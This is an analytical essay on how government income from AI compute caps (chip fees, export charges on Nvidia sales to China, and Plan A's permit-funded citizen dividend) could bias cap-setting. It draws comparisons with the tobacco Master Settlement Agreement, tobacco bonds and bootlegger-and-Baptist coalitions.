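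But uncertainty also helps critics, who can challenge a convenient estimate as easily as officials can defend it. A cap-setter could promise in advance to choose the bottom of the range of estimates, which would make any higher choice conspicuous, but someone would still have to decide which estimates define the range. And since honest people could disagree by millions of chips, outsiders would find it hard to prove that money had influenced any particular cap.

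### A catastrophe that officials would share

Officials who loosened an AI cap to raise revenue would be risking their own lives and their families' lives, because humanity could lose control of AI. Tobacco taxes don't carry this risk, since officials can collect them without smoking. Fear of death ought to influence officials who set a cap more than the prospect of a larger budget.

Some invented numbers show how strong an official's personal reason not to raise the cap could be. Suppose that raising it from 4 million chips to 5 million brings in another $35 billion a year but adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. An official who would pay $10,000 to spare one family member that risk would pay $40,000 to spare a family of four. Few officials would personally gain that much from the extra revenue. An official who would gain less, believed the risk estimate and had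 sole control of the cap would leave it at 4 million.

Uncertainty about the risk weakens this protection considerably. If the official thinks the added risk is one in 100,000, avoiding it is worth only $400 to the family. Nobody can measure such risks well enough to rule out either estimate, and the official has a reason to prefer the lower one.

Each official also has little influence over the decision and would bear only a small part of the harm. Dunleavy's 1985 article describes a standard calculation in political science, in which a person acts if the benefit, multiplied by the chance that acting changes the outcome, exceeds what the person loses by acting. Suppose an official accepts the one-in-1,000 estimate but has only a 1 percent chance of changing the decision by objecting. Objecting is then worth $400 to the official, who could easily lose a promotion over it. A one-in-1,000 chance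 of killing all 8 billion people also means 8 million expected deaths, nearly all of them outside the official's family of four. This reply explains silence better than active lobbying for a looser cap, because a small chance of changing the decision also reduces what an official can expect to gain from lobbying.

Voters face the same calculation, because learning about a policy takes time and a single vote rarely changes the result. Brennan and Buchanan give this as one reason why elections restrain governments only weakly.

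A weaker reply is that the revenue would arrive this year, while the catastrophe might come in a decade, when someone else held the office. But the official and their children would probably still be alive then, so the delay would protect the official's career more than it would protect them.

Shared danger should therefore deter officials from a large and obvious breach of the cap, but much less from a small increase that they can defend. It does not deter them from making the cap too tight, since that does not increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. Opposition to an overly tight cap would have to come from people who wanted more chips.

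### Four imagined chip funds

An agency funded only by a fee on chips could have a reason to keep a compute cap loose, even if a treaty set the cap and the agency's staff had no vote on it. Under a cap of 4 million chips, a fee of $100 per chip would pay for 2,000 staff at $200,000 each. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 million chips to stay equally strict. That would cut the agency's budget by two-thirds, although its staff would still have to inspect all the older chips. They could protect their income without campaigning for a higher cap, simply by being slow to report that the existing one had become too loose. The treaty's members could fix this cheaply by tripling the fee to $300, which is trivial for a chip that sells for more than $80,000.

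States that both vote on the cap and split the rent are much more worrying. If ten states share $240 billion equally, each receives $24 billion. That is half the budget of a state that spends $48 billion, but only 0.4 percent of the budget of one that spends $6 trillion. Raising the cap to 8 million would bring each state another $8 billion. Under majority rule, six heavily dependent states could outvote four that hardly needed the money, and countries outside the group would share the danger without receiving any of the income. Requiring consensus, as MIRI's draft agreement does, would let one cautious state block a looser cap, but it would also let one dependent state block a tighter cap, even when better algorithms made one necessary.

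If the rent instead goes to the 350 million people of one country, each receives about $690 a year. (Plan A, a real proposal, also includes a dividend.) Raising the cap from 4 million to 5 million would add $100 each. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death should accept that $100 only if the added risk is below one in 100,000. But the risk is harder to see than the $100. By Olson's reasoning, such a large group would organize poorly on its own, though a politician could organize it by promising a bigger dividend. The pressure to raise the cap would be far greater if AI replaced most paid work and households lived on the dividend.

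Lenders would have different interests again. Suppose a government has sold bonds backed by the rent, as American states have done with tobacco settlement payments, and owes the bondholders $200 billion a year. The bondholders get no more than that if the rent rises. In the original market, the rent covers the payments at any cap from about 3.1 million chips to 12.9 million, so the lenders have little reason to push for the revenue-maximizing cap of 8 million. But they would resist a cut to 3 million, where the rent is only $195 billion, and would probably want the cap kept well above that for safety.

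Lenders have no vote, but their contracts might let them sue over a change that reduced the rent. The government would also want to protect them, because a default would make future borrowing more expensive. The conflict would be worst in an emergency. If new evidence justified halting chip production, the government would still owe money it had already spent.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Groups with different motives can support the same restriction. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) takes its name from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could benefit from pleasing both groups without the two having to cooperate.

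People worried about AI risk could be the Baptists and chipmakers the bootleggers. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists* (Morriss 2008) adds a third group, the "televangelists," who use the Baptists' moral language but are after money. Morriss applied the term to the state attorneys general and private lawyers who sued the tobacco companies, and argued that their flexibility about health goals made a settlement possible. A chip fund that claimed to speak for safety while depending on chip rents for its income would be in a similar position.

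The type of levy would determine whether chipmakers and the fund wanted the same cap. Under a tax on excess profit they would share the rent, so in the original market both would do best at 8 million chips. If safety allowed 12 million, both could cite the dangers of AI to argue for a tighter cap. If safety required 4 million, both could support having a cap but oppose a strict one. A fee of $10,000 per chip would divide them, because chipmakers as a group would earn the most at 7 million chips and the fund at 14 million. If an auction collected all the rent, chipmakers would gain nothing from the cap.

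Morriss describes an earlier tobacco case in which such an alliance favored the industry. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, which anti-smoking campaigners counted as a victory. The ban saved companies money, since they had spent $200 million on such advertising in 1969, and made it harder for new brands to become known. It also ended the free anti-smoking advertisements that stations had been required to run alongside the paid ones. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 5.7 percent between 1967 and 1970, returned to its 1967 level by 1973, and then began a slower decline.

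A cap that suited chipmakers and the fund could still be the right one, just as Sunday closing might be good policy even though bootleggers profit from it. Yandle expected such coalitions to last until something outside them changed, such as technology or costs, which might happen quickly with AI chips. If demand grew as in the earlier example, the most profitable cap for both chipmakers and the fund would double, and they would have a reason to ask for a looser cap instead of defending a tight one.

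## Government income from AI chips: the US charge on sales to China and the Plan A dividend

The closest real case to a government earning money from a limit on AI chips is the US charge on sales to China. The limit is an export control, so it restricts where companies may sell chips, not how many they can make. The case is otherwise comparable. Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Washington restricted these exports because it feared that powerful chips would help China develop advanced AI and military technology. The government that decides how strict the controls are also takes a share of the sales it allows.

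### From a ban to a 25 percent charge

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to sell in China under earlier US limits. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked its sale there anyway. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses for it. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China, and the Commerce Department began issuing licenses at about the same time.

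The administration probably had reasons other than money for reversing its policy, because the promise of licenses became public about four weeks before the 15 percent share did. Cameron places the reversal after the revenue agreement, which makes the money look like the cause. It is harder to rule out money as a reason for the licenses themselves, since Trump told reporters in August that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent in return for his approval and had settled for 15.

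For the next chip, the H200, the government made payment a condition of permission from the start. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to vetted Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100 and more than six times as many as the H20. A rule that followed in January 2026 lets the Commerce Department approve exports of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case, according to the think tank IFP.

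Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the negotiation to members of two House committees on December 1, 2026. The committees released the transcript three days later, according to The Information's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales*. Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States and asked for 50 percent. Huang suggested 15, Trump decided on 25, and Huang accepted. When asked about Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, Huang said the company would pay the same share on those if the government requested it.

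Huang was a cautious witness. White House lawyers had sent his team guidance before the hearing, he repeatedly said he could not recall key details, and the four lawmakers present said his testimony did not satisfy them. His account of the percentages is still credible, because it is awkward for a president whose goodwill Nvidia needs. He described haggling over them, whereas a tax of the kind Pigou proposed would have started from an estimate of the harm the chips might do.

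The 25 percent charge is legally a tariff, though Cameron calls it a licensing fee. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export license applications. A tariff is a tax on imports, so the administration routes China-bound chips made in Taiwan through the United States and taxes them when they enter the country. The earlier 15 percent share had even less legal basis. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

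The Constitution bans export taxes, and few American rules are firmer, but the administration responded by changing the route the chips took. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to separate money from a compute cap by law.

### Critics and defenders of the charge

Critics in both parties thought the money would distort security decisions. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, warned in August 2025 that the H20 agreement set a precedent encouraging the government to license technology that strengthens Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." After Huang's testimony, another Democrat, Gregory Meeks, accused the administration of putting national security up for sale.

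The administration's main defense in 2025 was that the H20 posed little risk. Trump called it obsolete, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. If they were right, the sales did little harm and the public might as well share the profit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the arrangement could become a model for other industries.

That defense hardly works for the much more powerful H200. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang instead argues that licensed sales preserve American influence, while restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market for its own chips. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

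The case for or against the sales does not depend on the revenue. Officials should allow the sales without a fee if they are harmless or useful, and giving the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make dangerous sales any less dangerous. A charge could still be a fair way to share the profit from sales that officials have already found safe. The problem with the H200 charge is that the president negotiated it with the seller while deciding whether to allow the sales.

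### How much money was at stake

The US government has probably received very little from chip sales to China. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports minimal H200 sales, because both Washington and Beijing control shipments. Nobody appears to have published the total the Treasury has collected.

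Licenses are a poor guide to sales. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese companies. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals spanned six months. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. Tencent and Alibaba are both on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had their licenses.

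If each H200 sold for $30,000, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, the licensed H200s would bring in $17.4 billion, and the government's share would be $4.35 billion. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue, which is roughly $5 trillion. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to IFP. Selling two million at that price would give the government $15 billion, or 0.3 percent of a year's revenue. Huang estimated that the whole Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would still be only 0.5 percent of federal revenue.

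The United States therefore has influence over the limit but hardly depends on the income from it. The income is tiny, other taxes could easily replace it, and apparently no program relies on it. The case is a poor test of whether dependence on chip money would move a cap, but it does suggest that a leader may ask for money in return for relaxing a security restriction even when the budget barely needs it. A president can boast about a deal however little it raises for the Treasury, and budget theories like Niskanen's leave that motive out.

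Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them. The government would probably have approved more if revenue had been its main goal. This inference is uncertain because officials may not have decided on some applications, and extra licenses would have earned nothing if Beijing kept its companies from using them.

In mid-November 2026, Washington tightened its controls despite its stake in the sales. According to BigGo Finance, the new restrictions cover data centers in other countries that provide computing power to China remotely. This is only weak evidence that money does not decide the policy, because the 25 percent charge applies to chips that go to China, and the government earned nothing from it when Chinese companies rented chips elsewhere. Blocking those rentals could increase demand for H200s, on which the government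 does earn money. Refusing H200 licenses that Chinese companies were ready to use would be much stronger evidence.

More exports also do not necessarily increase the world's computing capacity. IFP estimates that if the supply of a scarce type of memory chip cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay production of about 75,000 B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. For each unit of processing performance exported, the world would forgo 1.7 units from the delayed B200s. The government could therefore earn more from the charge while total capacity fell. Export licenses determine who has the chips, and a government's financial interest in granting them may differ from its interest in a worldwide compute cap.

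Owning part of Nvidia would give the government a more lasting interest. Trump told the New York Post in December 2026 that he had thought about a government stake, and Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious. As a shareholder, the government would benefit from Nvidia's profits worldwide. Suppose that one company in the original invented market makes all the chips and keeps all the rent. A 10 percent stake would be worth $24 billion a year under a cap of 4 million chips and $32 billion under a cap of 8 million, so the government would give up $8 billion a year by choosing the stricter cap.

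### Plan A's permits and dividend

Plan A would involve far more money than the US charge on chip sales to China, and most of the population would come to live on it. It is the course recommended in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The agreement delays superintelligence until 2040, whereas companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

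Plan A recommends a plan that it does not expect governments to carry out. The effects that follow in its scenario, including the size of the dividend, are meant as predictions of what would happen if governments did.

The plan caps the total number of robots and amount of compute that countries may produce. Within the cap, companies buy permits at state auctions and can trade them freely. The American government then shares most of the proceeds equally, somewhat as Alaska does with its oil income. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan as giving the "majority of compute and robot permit fees" to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. In an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Larsen and his coauthor Romeo Dean discuss a dividend of $10 million a year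 by 2040.

The plan's own text says that countries cap their production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year, but Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize Kokotajlo's interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, mention one doubling a year. The lower figure may describe the whole economy, which Rodriguez and Cox report grows by about 85 percent a year in the scenario, close to a doubling. The number of machines could grow faster than that.

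The $45,000 dividend is consistent with the fourfold limit. In 2032, the United States may have up to 80 million robots and computing capacity equal to 5 billion H100s. If 80 million robots is four times the number a year earlier, companies need permits for 60 million new ones. At about $200,000 each, those permits would raise $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of roughly 267 million American adults. Robot permits alone could therefore fund the first dividend, and income from compute permits could cover whatever the government keeps. In this scenario, a chip fund would be part of a larger fund that might get most of its money from robot permits.

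The $1 million figure also fits better with the number of robots quadrupling each year than with it doubling. Paying that much to 267 million adults would cost $267 trillion a year. If the number of robots quadruples each year after 2032, companies would build 3.84 billion new ones in 2035, and permits at about $70,000 each would cover the payments. If the number only doubles, they would build 320 million, and each permit would have to cost about $830,000. These prices are guesses about a very strange economy, and even the initial $200,000 may be too low for a robot that could do most of a person's work.

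Growiec and colleagues compare Plan A with other ways to share the gains from AI. In their framework, selling permits and giving everyone an equal share of the money is equivalent to taxing capital and paying a basic income. One practical advantage they see in permits is that companies have to pay before they build anything, which makes the charge harder to evade than a tax on later profits, especially if inspectors monitor the zones where the robots and data centers are. Ownership would remain concentrated, because the public receives some of the income from the machines but owns none of them.

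### If growth had to stop

In Plan A's long pause, which begins in the mid-2030s, companies stop making AI more capable once it outperforms top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The pause applies to what AI can do, while production of robots and chips continues to grow. Permit income therefore continues too, so the dividend gives people little reason to end the pause early, which is a strength of the design.

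The dividend would fall if safety also required countries to stop adding chips and robots, because the state sells a permit only when a machine is built. Suppose that robots last five years, that each replacement needs a new permit, and that the number of robots has quadrupled every year. At the end of 2032, three quarters of the 80 million robots would be less than a year old, and only about 230,000 would need replacing in 2033. If growth stopped, the income from those replacement permits would come to less than $200 per adult.

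The state could instead rent out the right to operate a robot. Ignoring interest, a company willing to pay $200,000 for a five-year permit should be willing to pay about $40,000 a year. The table compares the dividends that robot permits would fund if prices stayed the same and the state paid out all the revenue.

| Situation | Permits sold once for $200,000 | Permits rented for $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
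| 2032, with 80 million robots | $45,000 | $12,000 |
| 2033, if the number grows to 320 million | $180,000 | $48,000 |
| 2033, if the number stays at 80 million | Less than $200 | $12,000 |

Renting out the permits protects the dividend if growth stops, and the rent would probably rise, since existing machines earn more when no new ones arrive. But the first payment would be only about a quarter as large as it would be from selling them. A government that wanted to impress voters in 2032 would be tempted to sell the permits once and leave its successors to deal with any halt in growth. Renting also leaves a reason to keep adding machines, because more machines fund a larger dividend.

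Growiec and colleagues' comparison with a capital tax works less well here because a capital tax raises money from all existing machines, while permit sales raise money only from the machines that companies add. Revenue from both can grow for years while the economy expands. If expansion stops, the tax still raises money, but permit sales nearly end.

They also discuss universal basic capital, in which everyone has a right to a share of the income from capital and cannot sell that right. People with such shares would still receive income from existing machines during a halt, and might gain from the scarcity.

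According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Most voters would then live on the dividend, and politicians who stopped growth would have to explain why the dividend had collapsed. This would be an almost pure case of fiscal dependence, because the dividend would make up most of household budgets, wages could not replace it, and people would have taken on rents and mortgages expecting it to continue. Voters would also elect the government that negotiates the cap.

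A larger dividend could lead each person to accept a larger risk. If the 2032 cap allowed 10 percent more new robots and the permit price did not change, each adult would receive another $4,500. In the earlier example of a chip dividend, an extra $100 justified an added risk of death of one in 100,000. At the same rate, $4,500 would justify an added risk of about one in 2,200. People who became much richer would probably pay more to avoid a given risk, but only if they recognized it.

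Wealth could also make a halt easier to bear. Someone who received $1 million in 2035 could lose 90 percent of it and still have $100,000. Existing robots would produce an enormous amount, and the government could tax that output to replace part of the lost permit income. If it prepared the tax in advance, people would fear a halt much less. The problem is therefore worst in the early years, when the dividend is already many people's main income but is still too small for them to save much of it.

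The dividend could also help the agreement survive. Plan S, another AI Futures Project proposal, is a nearly complete pause in AI research for an unspecified time. Growth would be much slower, and voters who had lost their jobs might see little benefit from the agreement. Plan A gives them a reason to defend it, a yearly check for $45,000. But the check depends on a cap that rises every year, so they would be defending a rising cap. The dividend could therefore build political support for having a cap while making a strict one harder to keep.

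American parties might also disagree on how high to set the robot cap, with Democrats wanting fewer robots to protect jobs and Republicans wanting more to create wealth. A large dividend would complicate this, because a strict cap would protect workers' jobs but also reduce the money they receive from permits.

### Growing compute as a danger in itself

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects that Plan A allows too much compute to accumulate. He argues that if the agreement collapsed, countries would race toward superintelligence with far more chips than they would have had without it.

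The objection depends on what limits AI progress. AI systems that do AI research could improve their successors faster and faster, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Software improvements alone might not sustain one if each new idea required large experiments and there were too few chips to run them. Davidson imagines a world where a shortage of compute prevents a software-driven explosion and the risk of human extinction is 10 percent. In that world, Plan A could make matters much worse, because the chips it permits would remove the shortage. If American computing capacity quadrupled each year from the 2032 level of 5 billion H100s, it would reach the equivalent of 320 billion by 2035.

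One possible answer is that researchers would have had years to study alignment by the time the agreement broke down, so even a faster race might start from a safer position. Countries and companies would not have to move as fast as their chips allowed, either. The plan also includes a deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China can each destroy the other's computing capacity if the agreement fails.

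A country whose citizens live on permit income would lose more if its data centers were destroyed, which should make it less willing to break the agreement. But it might also hesitate to punish a violation by the other side, since retaliation could end its own dividend. A rival that understood this might feel safe committing small violations.

If Davidson is right, the cap that matters for safety is below Plan A's, perhaps far below. Plan A could slow the growth of compute and let the number of robots grow faster. Since robot permits could pay for the first dividend by themselves, restricting chips might cost less than restricting robots. But robots also need chips, and a large robot workforce could build new chip factories quickly if the agreement ended.

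In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) says the team remains very uncertain about the best strategy and invites more research on whether the plan is feasible and desirable. Larsen also wants other people to write equally detailed scenarios for competing proposals, because working a plan out step by step makes hidden contradictions easier to find.

### Who would decide

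Another criticism, made in the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between countries. The essay's example from the scenario is a dispute over a risky way of training AI, which new transparency rules bring to light. The leaders argue and threaten each other until China's president agrees to ban the practice if the United States does too. In general, countries ban whatever a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. The critic objects that this is an agreement to share information, after which the strongest countries get their way. The critic also anticipates the reply that Plan A was only meant to propose a channel through which the United States and China could exercise their power. On that reading, the scenario is realistic about how great powers behave, but it gives smaller countries little protection.

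The gap matters more when large sums depend on how permits are divided. At $200,000 per permit, the right to build another million robots is worth $200 billion to the country that receives it. China has more people than the United States, and they would also start with different numbers of robots and chips. A limit per person would favor China, while a limit based on existing machines might favor the United States. There is no obvious compromise, and each government could argue that the formula that brings it the most money is the fair one.

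Weighting votes by bargaining power would probably make the financial pressure stronger. The countries with the most robots and chips would have the most power in the negotiations and the most permit income to lose. A small country that received no dividend might judge the danger more impartially, but it would have little power to insist on a halt. Even the two great powers might fail to lower the cap together, because whichever had the larger share would lose more by agreeing.

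In 2029, when the scenario's agreement begins, nobody yet depends on permit money, and the parties could still decide who may lower the cap, on what evidence, and what happens to the dividend if they do. By 2035, any government that proposed such a rule would be asking its voters to risk $1 million a year.

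## Tobacco settlement payments to the American states

Since 1999, American states have earned money from nearly every cigarette sold in the country while trying to persuade people not to smoke. The money comes from the settlement of lawsuits that more than 40 states brought against the tobacco companies in the 1990s, mainly to recover what they had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The settlement is a better test of fiscal dependence than chip sales to China because it has paid dozens of governments billions of dollars for more than 25 years.

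The attorneys general of 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 with the four largest cigarette makers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. *Tobacco Settlement* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the terms. The companies would pay roughly $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue paying forever. They also accepted limits on advertising. The states could spend the money on anything they liked. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately for another $40 billion.

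### How the payments follow cigarette sales

The tobacco settlement charges companies for the cigarettes they sell now, whereas an ordinary settlement would have charged each company for the harm it had already done. Viscusi and Hersch (2010) point out in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* that it therefore works like a tax on each pack. No state legislature voted on this charge, which together with the four separate settlements came to about 40 cents a pack. The companies passed the cost on to smokers.

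The agreement sets a base payment for each year, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018 onward. If the largest companies ship fewer cigarettes than they did in 1997, the payment falls by

base payment × 0.98 × (1 − current shipments / 1997 shipments)

A 10 percent drop in cigarette shipments reduces the payment by 9.8 percent. Payments also rise each year by 3 percent or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher. If smoking falls by about 3 percent a year, the two adjustments nearly cancel out and the states receive roughly the same number of dollars every year, though they would receive more if people smoked more.

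Each state's share of the money is fixed, however, so a state loses very little when its own residents quit smoking. Suppose a state has 2 percent of national cigarette sales and receives 2 percent of an $8 billion payment, while shipments are still close to their 1997 level. If a prevention program cuts the state's sales by 10 percent, national sales fall by 0.2 percent and the state loses about $314,000. If every state did the same, this state would lose about $15.7 million, or 50 times as much.

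Cigarette taxes give a state a much stronger reason to protect its own sales than the settlement payments do. States collected $15.6 billion from these taxes in 2008, so a state with 2 percent of that revenue would lose about $31 million if its sales fell by 10 percent. The tax probably matters more to a single state deciding how hard to fight smoking, although arguments about conflicts of interest focus mostly on the settlement.

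The attorneys general negotiated the fixed shares, starting from each state's smoking-related health costs. New York and California received almost identical shares, although Viscusi and Hersch estimate that New York had 15.2 percent of the costs and California only 8.6 percent. States that already had high cigarette taxes also received larger shares than their costs would justify.

### Laws against cheaper rivals

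Cigarette makers that did not sign the agreement did not have to make the payments, so they could undercut those that had. The signatories wanted protection, and the agreement gave the states a financial reason to provide it. Once the signatories have lost 2 percent of the market, each further 1 percent they lose cuts the payments by 3 percent, until the loss reaches about 17 percent, after which the cut grows more slowly. The cut applies only if the signatories' shipments have fallen below their 1997 level and an independent firm of economists finds that the settlement was a significant cause of the lost market share.

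A state can avoid the cut to its payments by passing and diligently enforcing a law that requires cheaper rivals outside the agreement to put comparable amounts into escrow. The money is held for 25 years in case the state later sues those companies. All 46 settling states passed such a law.

The penalty for weak enforcement can be severe, because states that enforced the law pass their share of the cut to those that did not. In an example from Haile's *Sin Taxes* (2009), the companies' loss of market share reduces an $8 billion payment by 15 percent, or $1.2 billion. If only New York had failed to enforce its law, it would bear the entire cut. Its normal share is about $1 billion, so it would receive nothing that year. When Haile wrote, the states and the companies were disputing as much as $5.3 billion for 2003 to 2008.

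There is a reasonable health argument for these laws. Without them, smokers could avoid the higher price by switching to a cheap brand, so a state that cared only about health might want them too. Like the Sunday closing laws that bootleggers and Baptists both supported, they served two interests at once. But they also apply to companies that did not exist at the time of the alleged wrongdoing. Viscusi and Hersch note that even a company selling a completely safe cigarette would have to pay.

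The protection was also far from complete. The signatories started with 99.6 percent of the market and had lost about eight percentage points by 2005. Viscusi and Hersch found no increase in market concentration that would suggest the settlement had stifled competition, and Philip Morris held 49 percent of the market in both 1998 and 2005.

### Borrowing against future payments

Many states did not want to wait for their money, so they turned to securitization, which means borrowing against future payments that then go to the lenders. A state would typically set up a separate company and sell it the right to some of the state's payments, and the company would issue bonds to investors. If cigarette sales fell faster than expected, the investors were supposed to bear the loss.

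New York City was the first to sell bonds backed by its settlement payments, in 1999. Twelve states raised $10.6 billion from such bonds in fiscal years 2002 and 2003, according to GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2003). By 2005, fifteen states had raised $16 billion, and Haile later counted at least twenty states that had sold bonds. Ohio made the largest sale, worth $5.5 billion, in 2007. Most states that sold bonds in the early 2000s were short of money, and in fiscal year 2003 they used 66 percent of the proceeds to cover budget shortfalls.

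Haile considers securitization a partial cure for the conflict of interest, because a state that has sold its payments no longer loses them when people quit smoking and can fight smoking more freely. Ohio's treasurer, Richard Cordray, argued similarly for the 2007 sale, warning that smoking bans, taxes or court decisions might shrink the payments. Selling them would transfer that risk to investors.

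In practice, states often kept part of the risk. Washington State sold only 29 percent of its payments. New York could sell $4.2 billion of bonds in 2003 only by pledging to make up any shortfall from its general revenue. A state with no legal duty to cover a shortfall might still worry about its reputation with lenders. Securitization is also an expensive way to borrow. Washington received $450 million from its sale, and investors had collected $848 million by 2013.

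ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt* (2014) reports that the bonds turned out badly. Smoking declined almost twice as fast as forecasters had expected. About $36 billion of tobacco bonds were outstanding in 2014, and the rating agency Moody's warned that up to 80 percent of the issues it tracked would probably default. ProPublica's *In Big Tobacco Cash a Boon Turned Burden* reports that lenders were due about $2.6 billion of the $6 billion that the tobacco companies paid out that year. These figures are twelve years old, and the condition of the bonds may have changed since then.

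The most extreme bonds required no payments for decades, while interest compounded. Governments used them to borrow $3 billion and promised to repay $64 billion. Ohio alone received $319 million and promised to repay $6.6 billion. Investors can claim only tobacco money, so taxpayers do not have to cover these debts, but investors keep their claim on future tobacco payments after a default.

Pacific Standard's *Trapped in the Tobacco Debt Trap* describes investors pressing local governments, such as Niagara County in New York, to rescue bonds hurt by a decline in smoking. In 2014, New Jersey agreed to give up $406 million of its future tobacco income to pay off two bonds early, and got $92 million in cash for its budget. The investors in these cases wanted better repayment terms, a milder demand than asking a government to tolerate more smoking.

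### Price v. Philip Morris

The clearest case of states taking a tobacco company's side came in 2003. In March, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay about $10 billion in *Price v. Philip Morris*, a consumer fraud case about "light" cigarettes. The company had to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. It told the state attorneys general that the bond might leave it unable to make its next settlement payment of $2.6 billion, due on April 15.

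Attorneys general from 37 states and territories asked the court to reduce the bond. According to Haile, they argued in their brief that "many State programs, including vital public health programs, depend on MSA payments." The judge reduced the bond to $800 million in cash and a $6 billion note. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005.

The attorneys general's brief relied heavily on the states' need for revenue, although a lawyer with no money at stake might also have supported a smaller bond out of fairness. Philip Morris had a good claim to an appeal, which it went on to win. Nor were the attorneys general asking for more smoking, since other companies would have kept selling cigarettes if Philip Morris had gone bankrupt. Several states then passed laws limiting appeal bonds in tobacco cases, to $25 million in Kansas and $150 million in California. Those laws help tobacco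 companies even in cases that do not threaten the settlement payments.

The states did all this for a small part of their income. In 2003, settlement payments made up less than 1 percent of revenue in every state except Mississippi, where they made up 1.1 percent. Even a minor source of income can influence officials if they might lose it suddenly. A state can replace 1 percent of its revenue fairly easily given a year or two, but Philip Morris sent its warning less than three weeks before the payment was due, and the states had already planned to spend the money.

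Haile thinks that the states would have stayed out of the case if they had spent their payments on tobacco control, as they had promised. That seems doubtful, because a program that helps people quit smoking also needs money to pay its staff in April, and the brief specifically mentioned health programs. Spending the money on a good cause gives its supporters a reason to protect the company that pays for it.

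### Did the money weaken tobacco control?

Haile argues that a state creates a conflict of interest when it pays for essential services with money from a harmful product. The state then needs sales to continue, so it shares a financial interest with the manufacturer and may avoid policies that would reduce sales. Haile suggests that this might partly explain why states spend so little on preventing smoking. Viscusi and Hersch agree that the settlement gave the states and the industry a common interest, but they are less sure that states should have spent the money on tobacco control, since other uses might have done more good.

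The states spent most of the settlement money on things other than tobacco control. From fiscal year 2000 to 2005, they allocated about $56 billion, including money from bonds. Health programs received 30 percent, budget shortfalls 23 percent, and tobacco control 3.5 percent. But neglecting prevention doesn't show that the states were protecting cigarette sales. A legislature may spend settlement money on roads simply because it wants roads. Most states had also spent almost nothing on prevention before the settlement, when they had less cigarette money to protect.

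The best evidence on this spending goes against Haile. *Special Interest Groups and the Allocation of Public Funds* (Singhal 2006) compares what states spent on tobacco control before and after the payments began. Median state spending rose from zero to $2.30 per person. The number of states that spent at least 50 cents per person rose from six in fiscal year 1999 to thirty-four in fiscal year 2001. Even the five states that already had large programs increased their average spending, from $4.15 to $7.67 per person.

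Singhal also compared states that received different amounts. For each extra dollar per person from the settlement, a state spent about 20 cents more on tobacco control. An extra dollar of ordinary income led to no extra spending on tobacco control. The average share of settlement money spent this way was lower than the marginal share. GAO found that states allocated about 7 percent of their payments to tobacco control in the first two years.

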